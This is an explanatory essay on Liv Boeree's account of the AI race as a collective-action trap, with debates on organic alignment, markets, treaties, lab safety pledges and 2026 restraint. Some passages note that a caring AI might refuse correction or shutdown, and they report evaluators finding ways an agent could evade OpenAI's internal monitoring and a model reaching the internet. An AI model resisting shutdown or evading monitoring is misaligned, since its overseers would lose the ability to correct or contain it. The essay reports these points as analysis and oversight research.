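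This argument doesn't depend on executives being greedy or foolish. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking that he tries hard not to pretend he knows what other people are thinking. He also believes that if people could steer a superintelligence, it could bring otherwise impossible abundance.

Boeree, Aguirre and Bourgon also discussed limits on computing power. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count than ideas or lines of code. If a limit applied to everyone, no company would have to hold back alone. But somebody would have to enforce it, and an authority that could inspect every data centre would have a great deal of power. Schmachtenberger had described this dilemma in 2023. He saw the world heading for either catastrophe or a dystopia that prevents catastrophe by surveillance, and wanted a third possibility with checks on whoever holds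 power.

### Shear's case against control

Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, thinks it is a mistake to aim for control at all. On Win-Win in September 2025, he argued that attempts to build fixed values into AI are destined to fail. He proposes "organic alignment", in which AIs learn to care about people as members of the same group. He models this on teams, human societies and the cells of a body. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, he contrasts this care for a local community with obedience to rigid rules.

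Shear's company, Softmax, is trying to produce such cooperation in small AI agents that pursue goals in virtual worlds. Softmax's *Media* describes the method as multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many agents learn by trial and error while interacting with each other. Shear hopes superintelligence will emerge as a society of diverse AIs rather than as a single runaway system.

If this works, selection could produce something much better than Hendrycks fears. Human evolution offers a precedent, as Boeree had pointed out to Moorhouse. Tribes did better when their members cooperated, and they ostracised people who took more than their share. But she added that a psychopath with powerful enough technology could still ruin things for everyone. Ostracism works because no member of a tribe is much stronger than all the others together, which may not be true of a society that includes superintelligent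 AIs.

AIs that learn to cooperate with each other may still not care about people. A tiger's cells cooperate extremely well, but the tiger still kills deer. Shear and Boeree discussed this problem and the difference between being capable of alignment and being aligned with humanity. Experiments with small agents can show how cooperation begins, but not whether it would extend to humans who are much weaker than the AIs.

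Shear answers part of Kokotajlo's worry in a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares*, where he calls for AI that can say no to harmful requests. Such an AI might refuse to help a dictator, as soldiers and officials sometimes do. But it might also refuse to let its developers correct it or switch it off, so much would depend on whether it had learned to care about the right things. Organic alignment also wouldn't remove the pressure to race. If it took longer than training an obedient assistant, a company that tried it could fall behind.

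### Cowen on slow institutions and calm markets

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, disputes how quickly AI will change the world. In a January 2026 debate with Boeree and her occasional co-host, Igor Kurganov, he argued that the biggest risk from AI may be the inflexibility of human institutions, and that how fast people adopt AI matters more than how capable it is. Even if an AI designs a new drug in a day, for instance, doctors still have to test it on patients over months or years.

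Cowen told Sana Labs he expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, raising US growth from perhaps 2% to 2.5%. The economy would then double in 28 years instead of 35. That would be a large benefit, but far short of the explosive growth he had argued against expecting on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He said he would raise his estimate if inefficient institutions rushed to make full use of AI.

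The AI race could still be fast even if growth is slow. An AI company can use its own models to write code and run experiments without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. A dangerous system might also do harm before many people had adopted it. Cowen's argument is stronger against fears of sudden mass unemployment, since employers have to reorganise their work before AI can replace many of their staff. It also gives investors a reason to expect less from winning, which might make the race less intense if they accepted it.

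Cowen also thinks that people who discuss AI risk pay too little attention to markets, which show little sign that investors expect a catastrophe. If investors thought the world might end soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. A 1% annual chance of extinction should add about one percentage point to interest rates, and a 10% chance about eleven. Ordinary interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect a 10% chance of extinction every year. They are much weaker evidence against a 1% chance, which would still be intolerable in any other industry, because many other things can move rates by a point.

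Boeree told Moorhouse that markets are very shortsighted, citing the low price of oil. That doesn't fully answer Cowen. Oil is cheap partly because buyers don't pay for the harm they do to others, whereas investors would themselves suffer in an AI catastrophe. She could reply that it is hard to profit from predicting the end of the world, since nobody would be left to pay out. A pessimist could borrow heavily and spend the money beforehand, but few people can borrow enough to move the market. Investors may also be wrong about a kind of event that has never happened.

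### Incentives on the podcast itself

In February 2026, Boeree released the first paid episode of her podcast, a collaboration with Google DeepMind and the data science platform Kaggle about testing AI models on poker and the deception game Werewolf. Google competes in the AI race she criticises. She disclosed the payment, writing that the views were her own but that she had "direct financial incentives".

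On 1 April 2026, Boeree hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, on whether governments or markets should control AI. In an ordinary debate, each speaker gains by making the other look foolish. Boeree tried different rules, using an "anti-debate" format designed by the producer Stephanie Lepp. It begins with opening statements, rebuttals and 11 minutes of free debate. The speakers then "steelman" an opposing case, putting it as strongly as possible, and look for weaknesses in the arguments. In the longest part, they spend 26 minutes trying to find a position that satisfies the concerns of both.

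## Her remedies and how they have fared

In November 2023, Boeree described to Clearer Thinking two ways out of a Moloch trap. One is to change the rules so that the harmful move no longer brings an advantage. The other is to change the players, so that they see where they are all heading and accept a short-term loss to avoid it.

A fairly small change to the rules can be enough to stop AI labs from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma between two labs, racing gains a lab one point whatever its rival does, so a fine of more than one point for racing would make even two completely selfish labs careful. Without a fine, the labs would be careful only if each leader valued a point for the rival at more than half a point for their own lab.

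In mid-2023 Boeree said on the Hear This Idea podcast that regulation had been the best way so far to limit the harm from badly aligned industries. Her examples were casinos, which have to check whether customers are becoming addicted, and polluting factories. In the TED talk a few months later, she said smart regulation might help but argued that the people running AI companies have the most influence.

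Rules also need a way to catch cheats. Boeree is excited by zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Greenberg mentioned a proposal to use related methods in disarmament, so that inspectors could confirm that an object is a nuclear weapon without learning how it works. An AI lab might similarly prove that it had kept to a limit on computing power without handing over its model. But the proof would cover only the computers the lab had declared, so inspectors would still have to find any hidden ones.

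### Three treaties

Boeree takes hope from three cases in which countries escaped a trap, though she admitted to Greenberg that her optimism depends partly on how well she has slept.

Her first case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which led to a worldwide phase-out of CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs were cheap and worked well, so she thinks an agreement should have been very hard to reach. Agreement was easier because chemical companies could develop substitutes, which let people keep their refrigerators, and because a few companies made most of the CFCs. Countries that joined the protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers, unlike Mike, who gained by staying out of the pact on Alexander's lake.

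The United States also had good reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer skin cancers, would still far exceed the cost. So the most important player was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The Center for Humane Technology made a podcast episode about the protocol's lessons for AI with Susan Solomon, one of the scientists who assessed the ozone hole.

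AI has no equivalent substitute yet. Specialised systems that design drugs or predict the weather could provide some of AGI's benefits with less danger, but they wouldn't satisfy a company that wants to automate most office work. Alignment research might eventually supply a substitute, if it produced safe systems nearly as cheap and capable as unsafe ones.

Nuclear disarmament is a closer parallel, and the one Boeree mentions most. She puts the peak at about 60,000 warheads in the late 1980s and the recent total at 12,000 or 13,000, a fall of roughly 80%. The United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all of them, so two governments could make most of the cuts. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and later treaties let them inspect each other's bases. Both had far more warheads than they needed to deter an attack, so they could give up thousands without becoming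 much less safe.

The AI race also has few leading players, and inspectors could count large data centres, though not improvements in software. But no AI company thinks it has more capability than it needs. Warhead numbers also took about forty years after the first bomb to peak, and the world was lucky to survive that long. If AI can speed up its own development, companies and governments may have much less time to reach an agreement.

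Boeree also credits countries that never built the bomb, such as Argentina, which she says took a short-term risk for the long-term good. But Argentina shared that risk with its rival, Brazil. In 1991 the two countries agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites, which gave each some assurance that the other was not building a bomb.

Nuclear arms control has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Most of the cuts made since the 1980s remain, but the two governments no longer have a binding limit or inspections to reassure them.

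Boeree's remaining example, the Antarctic Treaty, has lasted better. Twelve countries signed it in 1959, agreeing to use the continent only for peaceful purposes such as science. They set aside their territorial disputes without requiring anyone to give up a claim, and they allowed inspections of each other's stations. As Boeree says, Antarctica probably has plenty of resources, but it is very cold. Nobody had a profitable business there to give up in 1959, whereas AI companies already earn billions of dollars and their investors expect much more. The treaty is a better model for AI capabilities that no company has yet, because it is easier to give up a profit before anyone depends on it.

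All three cases are agreements between governments, so they support changing the rules more than waiting for better players. When Greenberg asked for examples of change from below, Boeree suggested the abolition of slavery and growing concern for animals. Greenberg pointed out that the United States had forced slaveholders to stop. Britain also needed an act of Parliament, which compensated the slaveholders. Disapproval did turn many people against dogfighting, but someone who gives it up doesn't lose a business to rivals who carry on.

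### What restraint costs a leader

The alignment researcher who responded to Boeree's talk on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that willing leaders would be enough, since their companies might fire them. The researcher thought it more useful to make restraint less of a disadvantage, so that companies can compete on safety, than to tell them to do so.

Boeree had much the same worry. She told Topol on *Ground Truths* that even enlightened leaders would be trapped. In *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the AI podcast series The Last Invention, she added that a lab that holds back its products may lose engineers who want to work on the newest and best ones. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the TED talk's emphasis, unless she expects leaders to use their influence mainly to get the rules changed.

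Whether a chief executive delays for safety depends on both willingness and cost. Suppose an executive would sacrifice 10% of the company's value to prevent a serious accident. That executive would refuse a six-month delay that cost 30%, but would agree to a rule that made rivals delay too and reduced the cost to 5%. A completely ruthless executive would not delay voluntarily at either cost, so persuasion still has a role.

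Greenberg gave the example of Apple, which has won goodwill by protecting its customers' privacy. But Apple makes most of its money from selling devices, so privacy costs it less than it would cost a company that depends on targeted advertising. AI companies might likewise compete on safety where it is cheap, or where customers can see it and will pay for it.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and several of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The episode suggests that formal authority over a lab may be worth little if the employees won't go along with it. Boeree told Topol, stressing that she was speculating, that the dispute seemed to be more about the board's trust in Altman than about safety, so it isn't a clear case of a company punishing caution.

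### What became of the pledges

Long before Boeree's talk, AI developers had promised not to race. One of the 2017 Asilomar principles, on avoiding races, was that teams building AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". Altman and Dario Amodei signed the principles, according to the podcast The Last Invention. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the podcast that competition had since compromised nearly all of them.

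In the talk, Boeree gave some credit to two newer pledges, OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment research and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. She wanted companies to compete to do more of this, turning the contest into a race to the top. But she had warned that the pledges were only words so far, as Topol reminded her in January 2024.

OpenAI made its promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI smarter than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. The company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike,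 resigned. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*, a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI later said the promise covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

The promise was also too vague to start a race to the top, because a rival that wanted to do better than OpenAI wouldn't have known what it had to beat. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. It also covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the company would use 15 times as much over the four years as in the first. Setting aside 20% of the original amount each year would come to about 5% of that total, and 5% each year would come to only 1.3%.

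None of this proves that the pledge failed because of competition. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which is what Boeree would expect, but a company without rivals might also prefer to use its chips for products. Some of Kahn's sources blamed office politics. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman, and once he stopped working at OpenAI, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share of chips. Another source said the shortages had started well before that.

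Anthropic was much more open about the role of competitors. In its current policy, it cites "a collective action problem" as the reason it dropped its 2023 promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, Firstpost reported. Semafor quoted an executive telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

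Anthropic was responding to a danger it expected but had not yet faced, a little like Boeree's runner, who dopes because others might. It concedes in the policy that no developer has yet had to pause while less careful ones continued.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide list only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Greenberg had mentioned a similar device to Boeree in 2023, the fundraising site Kickstarter, where backers pay only if enough others pledge, so nobody has to worry about being the only one. A conditional promise can solve a stag hunt in the same way, but Kickstarter can count pledges exactly, while Anthropic would have to judge what its rivals are doing in private.

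In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had reached the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold calls for work on security, closer monitoring of AI development and reports open to outside review, but it does not require a halt. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced later that month, was therefore its leaders' choice.

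Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything, and many expected Anthropic to make only safety efforts that wouldn't interfere much with its business. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't. But the original policy had one lasting effect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this kind became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Boeree's two approaches can therefore work together, since legislators may still be able to copy a voluntary pledge that a company can abandon.

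### Restraint in 2026

AI companies also gave up some time or secrecy in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. After a model reached the internet, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. These longer-lasting changes concern how OpenAI contains its models, not how fast it develops them.

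Two labs have also arranged for outsiders to evaluate them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks, and wrote that it could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. This looks like a small race to the top, although OpenAI may have been planning its programme before Anthropic's announcement.

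Outside scrutiny has already changed how OpenAI monitors its AI. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how the company watches its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. But competition limits how much evaluators can tell the public. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

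Governments have made less progress. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

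The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out, whereas Google and Meta lose little by not joining the Paris Call. The signatories also give up very little by joining, so the absence of others puts them at no great disadvantage. That absence would matter far more if the signatories later agreed to real limits on training.

### Her audience and her position in late 2025

Boeree's account of the AI race had begun to circulate before her TED talk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published an interview with her, *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI*, on 16 March 2023. Her conversation with Schmachtenberger went online the same month and has had more than 265,000 views on YouTube. In May she gave a joint talk at the Summit at Sea conference with Tristan Harris, a founder of the Center for Humane Technology. They blamed misaligned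 incentives for climate change, political polarisation and nuclear proliferation as well as the AI race. TED Talks Daily released the TED talk as a podcast episode on 8 December 2023.

Harris and the Future of Life Institute were already worried about AI, so their interest is weak evidence that her argument persuades doubters. Topol, a cardiologist who works outside the field, called the Moloch framing "exceedingly important". Andy Mills, who interviewed Boeree for The Last Invention, thought the framing described his own profession perfectly. He had watched news organisations chase attention with clickbait until they lost their values and, he believes, the public's trust.

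By that interview, released on 13 November 2025, Boeree was paying more attention to governments. The contest between the United States and China terrified her, because under current conditions it was a race to see "who can go off the cliff the fastest". She wanted both countries to try every diplomatic path first, and took the nuclear cuts after the Cold War as her model. She said hawkish talk about China was adding fuel to a fire already out of control.

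She also said that if there were absolutely no other option, she would rather the United States won, because Western values are closer to her own belief in personal freedom. Many people who want to speed up AI development give the same reason, and a Chinese official could make the same argument for China. Unlike those who want to speed up, Boeree doubts that anyone can win such a race safely and treats an American victory as a last resort.

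She was more sympathetic to the heads of AI companies than in the TED talk. Some of those she knew would have liked more time to test their products. She still wanted pressure on whoever had the most power, but thought nobody could fix the problem without admitting how few good options these people had.

Boeree hopes AI will help with problems such as cancer and climate change, and she doesn't want to stop technology. She called herself a "wisdom accelerator". In her view, people should first decide what future they want, then build institutions to match, and let those institutions guide the technology. She thinks technology now comes first and everything else has to adapt to it. Her proposal would take time, and a race leaves little of it, so the proposal depends on the diplomacy she wants to try first.
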